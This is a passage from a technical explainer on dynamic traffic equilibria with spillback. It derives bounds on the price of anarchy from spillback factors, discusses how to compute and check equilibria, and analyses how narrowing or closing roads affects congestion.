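The last step is to find the largest possible value of a · ln(1/a). The expression is 0 at a = 1, when traffic arrives as fast as it enters. It also approaches 0 as a approaches 0, because waits then grow quickly from one driver to the next but few drivers arrive per minute. Its derivative is ln(1/a) − 1, so the maximum is at a = 1/e, where the expression also equals 1/e.

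The delay share of any phase is thus at most 1/(ce), and the price of anarchy is at most

1 / (1 − 1/(ce)) = ce / (ce − 1).

If c is 1/e or less, the estimate allows every minute of arrivals to add a full minute of delay, so it gives no bound on the price of anarchy. The traffic itself need not behave differently at this value. In the two-road example, the price of anarchy never exceeds 5 even though c is 0.2.

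### How sharp the bound is

For c = 1, no better bound is possible. Bhaskar and colleagues credit a matching example to Koch and Skutella, and *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) reports that later authors found a sequence of networks that approaches e/(e − 1).

Turning the inequalities in the proof into equalities gives such a sequence. The main road has n stretches and no transit time. The capacity of the first stretch is e^(−1/n) times the inflow rate, and each later stretch has e^(−1/n) times the capacity of the one before. At the start of each stretch, a detour to the destination has the remaining capacity, and its transit time is just long enough that it becomes worthwhile only for the last driver. All drivers then follow the main road, and traffic arrives at 1/e of the inflow rate. The price of anarchy is 1.30 for one stretch, 1.41 for two, 1.54 for ten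 and 1.58 for a hundred. Many stretches are needed because 1 − 1/z is close to ln z only when z is close to 1, so delay has to build up in small steps.

For c < 1, the two-road network shows that no valid bound on the price of anarchy can be lower than 1/c. When the short road has a capacity and storage of ε and the long road has the remaining capacity, the worst spillback factor is c = ε/3, and the price of anarchy approaches 3/ε = 1/c as the volume grows. With ε = 1.5, for instance, c is 0.5, and the price of anarchy is 1.90 for 60 units and 1.99 for 600. This result is also calculated from the published example, and Israel and Sering do not state it.

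A guarantee for all saturated networks whose worst spillback factor is at least c must also cover those without spillback, so it cannot be lower than 1.58 either. The best possible guarantee lies between these limits and the theorem's bound:

| Worst spillback factor c | No guarantee can be lower than | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.96 |
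| 0.5 | 2 | 3.78 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

When spillback is mild, there is little room for improvement. Near the threshold the gap is huge, and the two-road network shows part of the reason. Once the short road is full, only the wait on the approach road grows, and the exact delay share is 1 − c. Substituting this share for S in the bound 1/(1 − S) gives 1/c, the true limit. The logarithm replaces 1 − c with ln(1/c), which is much larger when c is small, because all the growth happens in a single large step.

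Probably no network with strong spillback comes close to the theorem's bound. Waits would have to grow in small steps at many junctions in a row, all with the same low spillback factor. But while a full road discharges at a constant rate, traffic enters it as fast as it leaves, so the wait on it stays the same. A jam that covers several roads then grows only at its tail. This argument is not a proof, because outflow rates can change and a low inflow capacity can also cause spillback on a road that is not full.

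Israel and Sering asked in 2020 whether their bound is tight and whether any bound holds for c ≤ 1/e. No later work appears to have answered either question. Researchers have since mostly studied the model without spillback, trying to remove the restriction to saturated networks. Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2022), in *On the Price of Anarchy for Flows over Time*, proved that the bound e/(e − 1) holds on every network if a monotonicity conjecture is true. The conjecture is that a fixed amount of traffic never takes longer to arrive when it enters at a higher rate.

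Chen and colleagues extended the class of networks for which this is known to hold. But in October 2026 José Correa, one of the conjecture's originators, published a counterexample for general networks. Dahlmeier and colleagues note that the question remains open for series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The counterexample rules out this way of proving the bound, but the bound itself could still hold. *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* (Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch, 2026) reports that bounds for general networks are known only if one may adjust some capacities. So for now, a planner needs some such condition to have a proven bound, even if every road has unlimited storage.

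### Choosing a target

A planner will usually start from an acceptable loss and ask which spillback factor it requires. Solving the bound for c gives the answer. To guarantee a price of anarchy of at most R, it is enough that

c ≥ R / (e · (R − 1)).

For R = 2, the worst spillback factor must be at least 0.74, so no junction may ever lose more than about a quarter of its incoming capacity. This minimum falls to 0.55 for R = 3 and 0.41 for R = 10. The theorem cannot guarantee an R below 1.58, even if the planner eliminates spillback completely.

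The guarantee disappears at c = 1/e, so keeping c only just above that threshold would achieve very little. At c = 0.37 the bound is about 174, and small errors in the estimate of c change it drastically. The bound is much less sensitive near c = 1, where a drop from 1 to 0.9 raises it by only 7%. A sensible target is therefore around 0.75 or higher.

If the planner cares about total delay, the bound doubles. No driver arrives later than T_f, so the arrival times sum to at most M · T_f. Bhaskar and colleagues show that even in the best possible flow they sum to at least M · T_opt/2. The arrival rate in that flow never falls before the end, so at least half of the traffic arrives in the second half of the period. With c = 0.74, total delay is therefore at most about four times the optimum.

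### A finer test for each phase

The condition c > 1/e combines the worst spillback factor with the worst arrival rate, even if they never occur together. The proof also yields a test that keeps them together. It is enough that

(a_i/c_i) · ln(1/a_i) < 1

in every phase, with some fixed margin if there are infinitely many. If the largest value is S, the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − S). Israel and Sering don't state this test, but it follows from their proof and is subject to the same condition on shrinking queues.

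Suppose a full side street reduces the spillback factor at one minor junction to 0.2, but traffic still reaches the destination at 95% of the inflow rate. The network fails the condition c > 1/e. However, the value for this phase is (0.95/0.2) · ln(1/0.95) = 0.24, and if no other phase has a higher value, the price of anarchy is at most 1.32. With the same spillback factor, the phase's value would still be below 1 if the arrival rate fell to 78% of the inflow rate.

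A short phase can fail the test and still cause little delay, because the delay is at most the sum of s_i · Δ_i. If s_i is 2 during 3 minutes of arrivals, those minutes add at most 6 minutes to the completion time. The planner therefore needs to know both how long each phase lasts and how severe it is.

When the planner can compute the equilibrium, it is better to calculate the delay shares directly from the growth of the waits, because this avoids both the logarithm and the gap in the proof. In the two-road example, the delay share is 0.16 until the short road is full and 0.8 afterwards, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, even though c is far below 1/e.

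Such a calculation covers only the equilibrium the planner computed. Without spillback this is enough, because Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch showed in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time* (2021) that all equilibria of a network have the same travel times. With spillback, another equilibrium of the same network might have longer queues and a lower spillback factor.

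## Checking whether a network stays above the threshold

A planner who has chosen a target for the worst spillback factor c must then determine c for the network. Computing an equilibrium gives the exact factors for that equilibrium only, while a lower bound derived from the capacities is less precise but holds for every equilibrium.

### Computing an equilibrium phase by phase

Sering and Vargas Koch proved that equilibria exist by constructing one, and their construction also works as an algorithm. It starts with an empty network, calculates how the first drivers split over the routes and how long that split lasts, then repeats this for the next phase. The split within one phase is called a spillback thin flow.

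To calculate it, the planner needs to know which edges are active for the next drivers, which of those edges have queues, and each edge's inflow bound b_e, the greatest rate at which the edge can take in traffic when these drivers reach it.

The unknowns are the traffic x'_e on each edge, the growth rate ℓ'_v of the arrival time at each junction, and the spillback factors c_v. For an edge e from u to v, let ρ_e be the rate at which arrival times at v grow for drivers who use that edge:

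- ρ_e = x'_e / (c_v · ν⁻_e) if the edge has a queue;
- ρ_e = the larger of ℓ'_u and x'_e / (c_v · ν⁻_e) if it has none.

The values x'_e must carry the inflow r₀ from the source to the destination without losing any on the way. They must also satisfy five conditions:

1. At the source, ℓ'_s = 1.
2. At every other junction v, ℓ'_v is the smallest ρ_e of all active edges leading into v.
3. If drivers use an edge e into v, then ℓ'_v = ρ_e.
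4. For every active edge e leaving v, x'_e ≤ b_e · ℓ'_v.
5. If c_v < 1, then x'_e = b_e · ℓ'_v for at least one active edge leaving v.

Conditions 2 and 3 ensure that no driver gains by switching. Condition 4 keeps the inflow of every edge within its bound, because traffic enters edge e at rate x'_e / ℓ'_v. Condition 5 is the no-slack rule.

In the two-road example, the first phase ends when the short road is full. Its inflow bound is then 0.6, and all 3 units per minute still choose it. By condition 4, arrival times at the fork must grow at a rate of at least 3/0.6 = 5. The approach road has an outflow capacity of 3, so its ρ is 3/(3c), which equals 5 when c = 0.2. Arrival times at the destination also grow at rate 3/0.6 = 5, so the wait on the short road stays constant and the phase lasts as long as traffic keeps coming.

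The events that end a phase differ in how hard they are to predict. If α is the time since the phase began, measured at the source, a queue empties or an unused edge becomes active when

ℓ_v − ℓ_u + α · (ℓ'_v − ℓ'_u) = τ_e,

which is easy to solve for α. The events on full edges depend on the past. When an edge fills, and how much it can take in afterwards, depends on its outflow at the moment when the drivers reach its entrance, and earlier drivers have already determined that outflow. A program therefore has to store the outflow history of every edge.

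### What the computation costs

A mixed-integer program, which combines linear conditions with yes-or-no decisions, can find a spillback thin flow. The decisions are whether drivers use an active edge, whether a junction is free of spillback, and which of the two terms in ρ_e is larger on an edge without a queue. Each additional decision can double the number of combinations, and nobody knows whether a fast method exists.

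The question is open even without spillback. In *Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks*, Cominetti, Correa and Larré (2014) placed the problem without spillback in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method of finding one is known. They conjectured that a fast method exists for thin flows.

The check also takes longer when there are more phases. Sering and Vargas Koch point to networks where the number of phases grows exponentially with the size of the network. With spillback, it can also grow with the volume of traffic. In the network of Ziemke and colleagues, the phases repeat forever, so doubling the period during which traffic enters doubles the number of phases. Doubling the volume adds only one binary digit to the input, so no algorithm that lists every phase can run in polynomial time.

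A planner with a fixed volume M can stop checking at the driver who starts at time M/r₀, because the guarantee doesn't depend on later drivers. If the phases start to repeat exactly, checking one full cycle is enough.

### A bound from the capacities

Israel and Sering give a lower bound that requires no equilibrium. Let ν_min be the smallest inflow or outflow capacity in the network, ν_max the largest outflow capacity, ν_Σ the sum of all outflow capacities, and m the number of edges. In units of traffic for which ν_min ≤ 1 ≤ ν_Σ, their Lemma 2 states that every spillback factor is at least

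(ν_min/ν_Σ)^m · ν_min/ν_max.

In the two-road example, the bound is (0.6/6)³ · (0.6/3) = 0.0002, although the true value is 0.2. For a network of twelve roads, each with a capacity of 1, the bound is about 10⁻¹³. Israel and Sering needed only some positive number to show that the price of anarchy stays bounded as the volume grows.

The bound is so small because it assumes the worst case at every step. Blocked junctions can form a chain up to m edges long, and at each junction the bound assumes that the blocking road is the smallest in the network and that the incoming capacity is the sum of all capacities.

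On saturated networks, the junction rules give a much better bound. The following derivation is not in the published work and assumes that each edge's inflow capacity is at least its outflow capacity.

Let Y_v be the planned flow through junction v, the total rate at which the quickest flow passes through it. On a saturated network, Y_v is also the total outflow capacity of the edges entering v. If v has spillback factor c_v < 1, each incoming edge discharges at no more than c_v times its capacity, so at most c_v · Y_v can pass through v.

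By the no-slack rule, some outgoing edge g, leading to a junction w, is taking in traffic at its limit. If g is not full, this limit is its inflow capacity, which is at least y_g. If g is full, it has a queue and discharges at rate c_w · y_g, so it also takes in traffic at that rate. In either case at least c_w · y_g passes through v, and therefore

c_v ≥ (y_g/Y_v) · c_w.

A blocked junction keeps at least the blocking road's share of the planned flow. If the blocking road is itself held up, this minimum is multiplied by the next junction's factor.

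The planner can apply this rule backwards from the destination, where the factor is always 1. For each road leaving a junction, the planner multiplies the road's share by the bound at the next junction, and the smallest product is the junction's own bound. One pass is enough because the quickest flow in a saturated network uses every road and never sends traffic in circles, so the network has no loops. The planner can skip the source, because the model gives the roads leaving it unlimited storage. The planner can also skip any other road that has enough inflow capacity and room for all the traffic that could queue on it.

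| Layout beyond the source | Guaranteed c | Bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| One even fork | 0.5 | 3.78 |
| One fork, 60/40 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| One even three-way fork | 0.33 | none |
| Two even forks in a row | 0.25 | none |
| One fork, 80/20 (two-road example) | 0.2 | none |

The four-road network of Bhaskar and colleagues has one even fork after the source. The value of c is at least 0.5 no matter how little storage the two roads after this fork have, but Lemma 2 guarantees only 0.0008.

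Merging roads don't lower the guaranteed factor under this rule, because a junction with a single exit has a share of 1 and passes on the next junction's factor. But a single fork where either exit could fill up limits the guaranteed factor to 0.5, so the method cannot certify the 0.74 needed to bound the price of anarchy at 2. If only the larger exit of an 80/20 fork can fill, the guaranteed factor is 0.8, which bounds the price of anarchy at 1.85.

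The bound cannot be improved without using more information about the network. In the two-road example, it equals the true value. A network with two even forks in a row can also reach its bound of 0.25. Suppose traffic arrives at the first fork at rate 4, and the plan sends half of it down a detour and half on to the second fork, where a short road and another detour each have a capacity of 1. If both detours are long and there is little storage, everyone heads for the short road. The short road admits only 1 of the 2 units that the road between the forks could discharge, so the road between the forks also fills up and then admits only 1 of the 4 units arriving at the first fork.

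On other networks, the bound may be far too pessimistic because it ignores transit times and storage. If the long road in the two-road example took 0.9 minutes instead of 2, drivers would start using it before the short road filled up. No spillback would occur and c would be 1, but the guaranteed value would still be 0.2. A guaranteed value below 1/e is therefore a reason to compute an equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that there is a problem.

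A similar rule works on networks that are not saturated. The numerator is then the blocking road's outflow capacity times the next junction's factor, or the road's inflow capacity if that is lower. The denominator is the total outflow capacity of the roads entering the junction.

### One network, many equilibria

The phase-by-phase method finds only one equilibrium, and the worst spillback factor may occur in another. In 2020, Israel and Sering called it an open question whether travel times can differ between equilibria of the spillback model. A small change to the two-road example shows that they can differ greatly.

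Suppose the long road takes exactly 1 minute. The wait on the short road reaches 1 minute just as that road fills up, so from then on both roads are equally quick. Of the 3 units that start each minute, suppose *a* choose the short road and the rest choose the long one. All five thin-flow conditions hold for every *a* between 0.6 and 3, with a spillback factor of 0.6/*a* at the fork.

With a = 0.6, the short road admits everyone who chooses it, and the last driver arrives at minute 21. With a = 3, the last driver arrives at minute 100, and any completion time between these two is also possible. Even in the worst case, no driver has a reason to switch roads, because everyone waits in the same queue on the approach road and either road takes 1 minute beyond the fork. The quickest flow takes 20.8 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4.8, although one equilibrium is almost optimal.

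An exact tie like this might seem too much of a coincidence to worry about. But the results on either side of it are just as far apart:

| Transit time of the long road | Lowest spillback factor | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 20.99 |
| 1 | between 0.2 and 1 | between 21 and 100 |
| 1.01 | 0.2 | 100 |

A difference of about one second in transit time can therefore change the network from having no spillback to having a factor far below 1/e. Olver and colleagues showed that without spillback, small changes to a network cause only small changes in its equilibria. Ziemke and colleagues asked whether this remains true with spillback, and pointed to simulations in which a slight change in behaviour had transformed the pattern of congestion. The table shows that with spillback, small changes to a network can have large effects. A planner who has only rough measurements of transit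 times and storage should therefore repeat the calculation with slightly different values and use the lowest factor found.

Ties can also arise without fine-tuning. Once drivers divide between a street and a bypass, the two take equally long. If the street then fills up and its outflow stays constant, everyone takes the same time to get through it, so the tie persists however drivers split. This happens in the network of Ziemke and colleagues. For several seconds from driver 54 on, the thin-flow equations allow anything from 4 to 6 of the 6 units per second to take the two streets. Traffic reaches the destination at the same rate whatever the split, but the spillback factor at the end of the approach road varies between 1/2 and 1/3.

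Boyles, Melson and colleagues (2013) found infinitely many equilibria in a related traffic model, on a network where a road splits and then merges again. They regard this as an artefact of the modelling assumptions, particularly the assumption that traffic moves at a constant speed until the density reaches a critical value. They discuss a piecewise-linear relation between density and flow as one remedy.

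A planner can search for the lowest factor in each phase by adding an objective to the mixed-integer program. This search may still miss the worst equilibrium, because a choice that does less damage in one phase can lead to more damage later. The bound from the capacities avoids this problem because its derivation makes no assumptions about how drivers choose.

### Factors that fall late

A computation that stops too early can also overestimate c. In the network of Ziemke and colleagues, the factor at the end of the approach road first falls to 1/2, then returns to 1 when drivers start using the bypass.

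The driver who starts at second 53 reaches the end of the approach road at second 56 and finds the first street full again. The second street is also full, so the first can let out only 2 units per second and can let in only 2 of the 6 that arrive each second. This gives a factor of 1/3, which is below 1/e. The paper's diagram shows 1/2 here, but according to its text, the drivers who start in the 8 seconds from 53 to 61 take 24 seconds to pass this point, which also gives 1/3.

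A planner who stopped at driver 50, after the routes and factors had hardly changed for half a minute, would have reported a worst factor of 1/2. The capacity rule for unsaturated networks gives the right answer without any computation. The second street guarantees a factor of 2/3 at its entrance, and the first street has half the capacity of the approach road, so the factor there is at least 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3.

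The low factor returns in every cycle. Traffic that departs over 18 seconds arrives over 34 seconds, so the queue on the approach road keeps growing, even though the network could carry all the traffic without delay. Ziemke and colleagues describe the price of anarchy in their example as unbounded. Travel times do grow without limit, but the ratio of completion times on a fixed network is bounded, and here it tends to 34/18, or about 1.9.

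### What a simulation can add

Exact computation is infeasible for large road networks, so planners use simulations. Ziemke and colleagues ran their example in MATSim, where vehicles move through first-in-first-out queues and can enter a road only if it has space.

The researchers used time steps of 1/16 of a second and vehicles of 1/256 of a unit, and let 768,000 vehicles enter over 500 seconds. Each simulated driver chose among the three routes and adjusted this choice over 1,000 iterations. In each of the first 800, a third of the drivers picked the route that had worked best for them so far, a third kept their previous route, and a third chose at random, favouring better routes. The researchers switched off the random choice for the last 200 iterations. They ran the simulation 20 times with different random numbers.

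In the individual runs, the phases of the oscillation lengthened over time. Ziemke and colleagues suspect that small errors in route choice accumulate, since each vehicle affects those behind it. Slightly fewer drivers used the route through both streets than in the exact equilibrium, so overall travel times were slightly lower. Some drivers could still have saved time by switching, so the simulation had not fully converged.

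This suggests that a spillback factor measured in a simulation may be too high. The random errors happened to relieve the road that causes the blockage, and the procedure does not search for the worst equilibrium. Averaging over runs makes the problem worse because the low factors occur at different times in different runs, so the average partly hides them. It is safer for a planner to take the lowest factor from each run separately. Better advice may come from MATH+'s *AA Mobility*, a project at TU Berlin that runs until October 2028 and aims to turn the theory of these equilibria into guidelines for using MATSim.

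### Drivers who react to current queues

In an instantaneous dynamic equilibrium, drivers don't anticipate how queues will change. At every junction, they choose the route that looks quickest given the current queues. *The Price of Anarchy for Instantaneous Dynamic Equilibria* cites an earlier algorithm by Graf and Harks that computes such flows in finite time.

In the two-road example, such drivers make the same choices as drivers with foresight. The short road never appears to take more than 1 minute, so they all choose it and c is again 0.2.

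In the network of Ziemke and colleagues, the result depends on how drivers estimate a wait, which is usually defined as the queue divided by the road's outflow capacity. When both streets are full, drivers using this definition estimate 1 + 58/3 = 20.3 seconds for the first and 1 + 28/2 = 15 seconds for the second. The total of 35.3 seconds is less than the 42 seconds on the bypass, so nobody ever takes the bypass. The network then delivers only 2 units per second, and the completion time tends to three times the optimum instead of 1.9 times.

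The estimate is wrong because spillback has cut the first street's outflow from 3 to 2. A navigation app that divided the queue by the current outflow would estimate 30 seconds for the first street (1 + 58/2) and 45 seconds for both, and would send drivers to the bypass.

The bound from the capacities still holds for such drivers, because it depends only on the junction rules. But a factor above 1/e no longer guarantees anything about the price of anarchy. The proof of that guarantee assumes that the last driver could not have arrived earlier by another route, and drivers who misjudge the queues often could have.

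### Several destinations

Real traffic has many destinations. Cominetti and colleagues proved that equilibria exist with many destinations if there is no spillback, but Sering and Vargas Koch left the case with spillback open. Drivers with different destinations have different earliest arrival times at the same junction, so a driver who starts later can get ahead of one who started earlier. This means we can no longer compute an equilibrium by letting drivers in one after another.

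When drivers have different destinations, the spillback factor also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose the short and the long road in the two-road example lead to different destinations. Of the 3 units of traffic per minute, 0.7 are bound for the short road's destination, but that road can carry only 0.6. Once the short road is full, the approach road can discharge traffic only as fast as the short road admits its share. The approach road's outflow therefore falls to 3 · 0.6/0.7 = 2.57 units per minute, and the factor falls to 0.86. Drivers bound for the other destination also have to wait, although their road has spare capacity. Since nobody can switch roads, the queue keeps growing until demand falls.

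If the junction rules stay the same, the capacity bound still holds, with the planned flow now including traffic for all destinations. In this example, the bound still guarantees a factor of 0.2. The theorem that turns such a factor into a bound on the price of anarchy applies only when there is a single destination.

### Junctions that do not share fairly

Fair allocation models a zipper merge, but many real junctions have priority roads or traffic lights. Suppose roads with capacities 4 and 2 merge into a full road that admits 3 units per minute. Under fair allocation, the smaller road would discharge 1 unit per minute. If the larger road has priority, its traffic fills all 3 units and traffic on the smaller road stands still.

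The junction still lets through as much traffic in total, so the capacity bound remains valid for the total. But it no longer holds for each road separately, and the price-of-anarchy theorem requires every road to keep its fraction. With priority rules, this fraction can be 0 on a minor road, however mild the spillback is.

Traffic lights can restore some protection. If the signals at a blocked junction give every incoming road at least 80% of its fair share, a guaranteed factor of 0.5 falls to 0.4 for the worst-treated road, just above 1/e (about 0.37). The reduction applies at each blocked junction in a series, because a road that receives less than its fair share also admits less traffic from the junction upstream.

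## Narrowing and closing roads

If a network fails the check, the planner has to change it or the way drivers use it. One option is to reduce road capacity. Bhaskar and colleagues designed a policy that does this for networks without spillback, and it produces the saturated networks that the guarantee requires. But the policy does not control the spillback factor, so a planner concerned about spillback has to narrow some roads further or close them.

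### Cutting every road to its planned rate

The planner needs to know the network, the inflow and the volume M. The procedure of Bhaskar and colleagues then has two steps:

1. Find the quickest flow by binary search over the deadline, and read off its static rates y_e.
2. Lower the capacity of every road to its rate y_e. A road with a rate of 0 closes.

In the two-road example, a deadline of 20 minutes allows 55.2 units and a deadline of 25 minutes allows 70.2, so the search narrows to 21.6 minutes for 60 units. The procedure takes polynomial time because each test of a deadline requires solving only a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist, and halves the range of possible deadlines.

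The quickest flow still fits the narrowed network because it never sends traffic along a road at more than the rate y_e. Narrowing can't create a faster flow, since any flow that fits the narrowed network also fits the original one. The optimum is therefore unchanged, and without spillback the narrowed network's equilibrium takes at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as long. Bhaskar and colleagues stress in the journal version of the paper that they compare this equilibrium with the optimum of the original network, so the planner doesn't achieve a good ratio merely by making the optimum worse.

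The same capacity cut keeps total delay to at most 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16, times its minimum. The flow with the least total delay can take exponentially many numbers to describe, but the planner doesn't need to compute it because the cut depends only on the quickest flow.

Saturation also requires the total rate |y| to equal the inflow r₀, which cutting roads does not ensure. If the quickest flow uses only part of the inflow, the planner must also reduce the inflow, for instance by narrowing a single approach road at the source. Correa and colleagues obtain the same constant of 1.58 by reducing only the inflow.

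Even without spillback, the policy cannot enforce the optimum, because capacity limits how fast traffic leaves a road but not how many drivers join the queue. The four-road network from the proof of the guarantee is already saturated, so the policy changes nothing there, and the equilibrium still takes 3 minutes instead of 2.5.

### Why the cut does not stop spillback

In the original two-road example, where the long road has a capacity of 3, the policy's only change is to narrow that road to 2.4. No driver uses the long road, so the spillback factor at the fork stays at 0.2 and the last driver still arrives at minute 100.

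The policy fails here because it matches capacities to the planned flow without accounting for storage. Whether a road fills up depends on how many vehicles it can hold and how long a wait drivers will accept before they choose another road.

A planner can get around this by choosing a slower target flow. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that their proof never uses the fact that y is the quickest flow, so the result holds for any static flow repeated over time. The derivation of the bound with spillback doesn't use it either. The planner can therefore cut the roads and the inflow to the target flow's rates and compare the equilibrium with the target's completion time. This helps if the target is only slightly slower and the spillback factor rises a lot.

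### Narrowing the short road further

A driver who enters a full road with no blockage ahead needs σ/ν⁻ minutes to get through, because σ units have to leave at rate ν⁻. Suppose the alternative from the same fork takes D minutes. If σ/ν⁻ is greater than D, drivers start using the alternative before the road is full. If it is less than D, the road fills first and the queue spills back.

Lowering the outflow capacity raises σ/ν⁻, so a narrow enough exit makes drivers switch in time. In the two-road example, σ is 0.6 and D is 2, so the outflow capacity has to be below 0.3. The following figures come from applying the model's rules to this example with 60 units of traffic:

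| Outflow capacity of the short road | Minutes to get through it when full | Completion time, long road at 2.4 | Completion time, long road at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.31 | 1.94 | 194 | 194 |
| 0.29 | 2.07 | 24.3 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 25.1 | 22 |
| closed | – | 27 | 22 |

Moderate narrowing makes matters worse because everyone still uses the short road, which now carries less traffic. Narrowing it to just below 0.3 cuts the completion time from almost 200 minutes to about 24. When the long road has a capacity of 2.4, the short road still fills up eventually because the two roads together can no longer carry the inflow. But drivers are already using both roads by then, so the spillback factor at the fork is about 0.9.

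The last column shows how much harm the standard cut does here. With its original capacity of 3, the long road can absorb all the traffic that leaves the short one, so no spillback occurs. The last driver arrives at minute 22, close to the optimum of 21.6. A planner who intends to narrow the short road should therefore leave the long road as it is.

The same rule explains what happens in the network that Sering and Vargas Koch used to introduce their model. The short road has room for 8 units and the alternative takes 7 minutes, so the short road's outflow capacity must stay below 8/7, or about 1.14, to prevent spillback. At a capacity of 2, the road spills back and 60 units take 32 minutes, compared with 28 minutes at a capacity of 1. The standard cut would leave the capacity at 2, because the quickest flow uses all of it.

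Removing one of two identical lanes does not make drivers switch sooner, because it halves both the storage and the outflow capacity and leaves their ratio σ/ν⁻ unchanged. To make drivers switch sooner, the planner has to restrict the exit while keeping the storage behind it, for example with a traffic light at the far end.

Without spillback, narrowing can have equally uneven effects, but only on more complicated networks. Dahlmeier and colleagues studied the travel time that drivers eventually face when traffic enters at a constant rate. In one of their networks, reducing a road's capacity from 1.1 to 0.3 raises this travel time from 2 to 4, and reducing it further to 0.1 lowers the travel time to 3. They proved that on series-parallel networks, extra capacity never increases the eventual travel time, except in special cases where capacities exactly balance the inflow. The two-road example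 is series-parallel, so the jump in the table is due to spillback.

Because of the jump, the planner must also know the short road's storage and the long road's transit time precisely enough to keep the outflow capacity below 0.3. An outflow capacity of 0.2 allows for an error of about a third in σ/ν⁻, and with the long road at 2.4 it adds less than a minute compared with 0.29.

### Closing the short road

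Closing the short road avoids this risk. The last driver then arrives at minute 27 instead of minute 100, still 25% above the optimum of 21.6. The spillback factor at the fork cannot fall below 2.4/3 = 0.8. If the long road has room for 16.8 units, which is the most it ever has to hold, the factor stays at 1.

A factor of 0.8 is above 1/e, but the theorem does not yet apply. The remaining network can carry only 2.4 of the 3 units that arrive per minute, so the planned rate is below the inflow, and the approach road is wider than the planned flow requires. The planner can fix both problems by narrowing the approach road to 2.4 units per minute. The surplus traffic then waits on the approach road, which has unlimited storage, and traffic reaches the fork as fast as the long road can carry it. The completion time remains 27 minutes.

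The theorem now compares the equilibrium with the optimum of the remaining network, which is also 27 minutes. To judge the policy as a whole, the planner must also count how much the closure worsened the optimum. A simple estimate is available for this. Let y′ be a flow that remains after the closures and never exceeds the original rates y, and let s = |y′|/|y| be the share of the planned rate that it keeps. Repeating y′ delivers the volume M by

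T′ = (M + Σ τ_e · y′_e)/|y′| ≤ (M + Σ τ_e · y_e)/|y′| = T_opt/s.

So closures that keep a share s of the planned rate make the optimum at most 1/s times as long. In the two-road example s is 0.8, and 21.6/0.8 is exactly 27. If the planner then cuts the roads and the inflow to y′, the completion time is at most

(1/s) · ce/(ce − 1)

times the original optimum, where c is the worst spillback factor after the changes. With s = 0.8 and c = 1, this comes to 1.98, compared with an actual ratio of 1.25.

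Some closures barely reduce the planned rate. In the example with 200 edges of capacity 1, closing the short edge removes only 1% of it and cuts the completion time from 102 minutes to about 2.03 minutes, close to the optimum of 2.01.

### A closure policy that always prevents spillback

The estimate for the optimum leads to a policy that works on every network in the model. The planner first finds the quickest flow y, then closes roads until every junction beyond the source has only one exit. The planner then chooses a flow y′, which never exceeds y, on the remaining roads and reduces each road's capacity to its rate in y′.

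At each junction beyond the source, the capacity of the single exit now equals the total capacity of the roads leading in. Traffic can never arrive at a junction faster than it can leave, so queues can form only on the roads that leave the source, which have unlimited storage. Every spillback factor is therefore 1 in every equilibrium, however little storage the other roads have.

Drivers in such a network choose a route only at the source, as they do inside each block of the networks that Chen and colleagues found to be immune to Braess's paradox. All queues form at the source, so the routes behave like separate parallel roads, even where they merge. Correa and colleagues showed that the price of anarchy for parallel roads is at most 4/3, so the completion time is at most 4/(3s) times the original optimum.

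This argument combines published results in a way that Israel and Sering did not. In a narrow sense, it answers their question of whether a planner can enforce c > 1/e, because closing and narrowing roads can even enforce c = 1. But the share s may be tiny. If a fork has ten equal exits and the planner keeps only one, s is 0.1 and the traffic may take ten times as long as necessary, because of the closures, not selfish routing. Nobody appears to have answered the more useful question of whether a planner can keep c above 1/e and still have the traffic finish within a fixed multiple of the original optimum, whatever the network.

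### Choosing which roads to close

Most networks do not need such drastic treatment, because many forks never cause trouble. Israel and Sering left open how to identify the roads most vulnerable to spillback and how to decide which to expand, narrow or close. A planner can use the quantities above as a starting point.

A road is a good candidate for closure if it carries a small part of the planned flow and fills before drivers turn to the alternatives. Closing a road that carries a fraction p of the total planned rate keeps a share of at least 1 − p, so it makes the optimum at most 1/(1 − p) times as long. For a fork where either exit can fill, the bounds on the completion time, relative to the original optimum, are:

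| Fork | Both exits open | Smaller exit closed |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.78 | 3.16 |
| 60/40 | 12.5 | 2.64 |
| 80/20 | none | 1.98 |
| 90/10 | none | 1.76 |

The last column multiplies 1/(1 − p) by 1.58 and assumes that the planner cuts the remaining roads and the inflow to match. The figures support closing an exit at an uneven fork, where little capacity is lost and the guaranteed spillback factor was worst. They do not show that an even fork should lose an exit, because both bounds there are pessimistic and the closure would certainly remove half the capacity to prevent spillback that may never happen. The planner should compute the equilibrium before closing an exit there.

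Closing one road sends its drivers elsewhere and may create spillback at another fork, so the planner has to repeat the check after every change. The planner can close the most promising candidate, recompute the equilibrium, and continue until no single closure helps, but this may miss closures that help only in combination. Trying all combinations is possible for a few roads, but 20 candidates give about a million subnetworks, and computing the equilibrium for each one may be slow.

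Probably no fast method always finds the best roads to narrow or close. For static traffic, Tim Roughgarden's *On the Severity of Braess's Paradox* showed that designing networks for selfish users is computationally hard. The closest result for flows over time is from Dahlmeier and colleagues, who proved that it is NP-hard to decide how a planner with a limited budget should add capacity to minimize the eventual travel time. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

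The proof deals almost directly with choosing a subnetwork, because many roads in its networks start with a capacity of 0, so spending the budget means deciding which roads to open. A good solution exists only if certain pairs of junctions can be connected by routes that never meet, and deciding whether such routes exist is known to be hard. Unless P = NP, the planner cannot achieve the original target in polynomial time on networks with n junctions, even with a budget almost n times as large.

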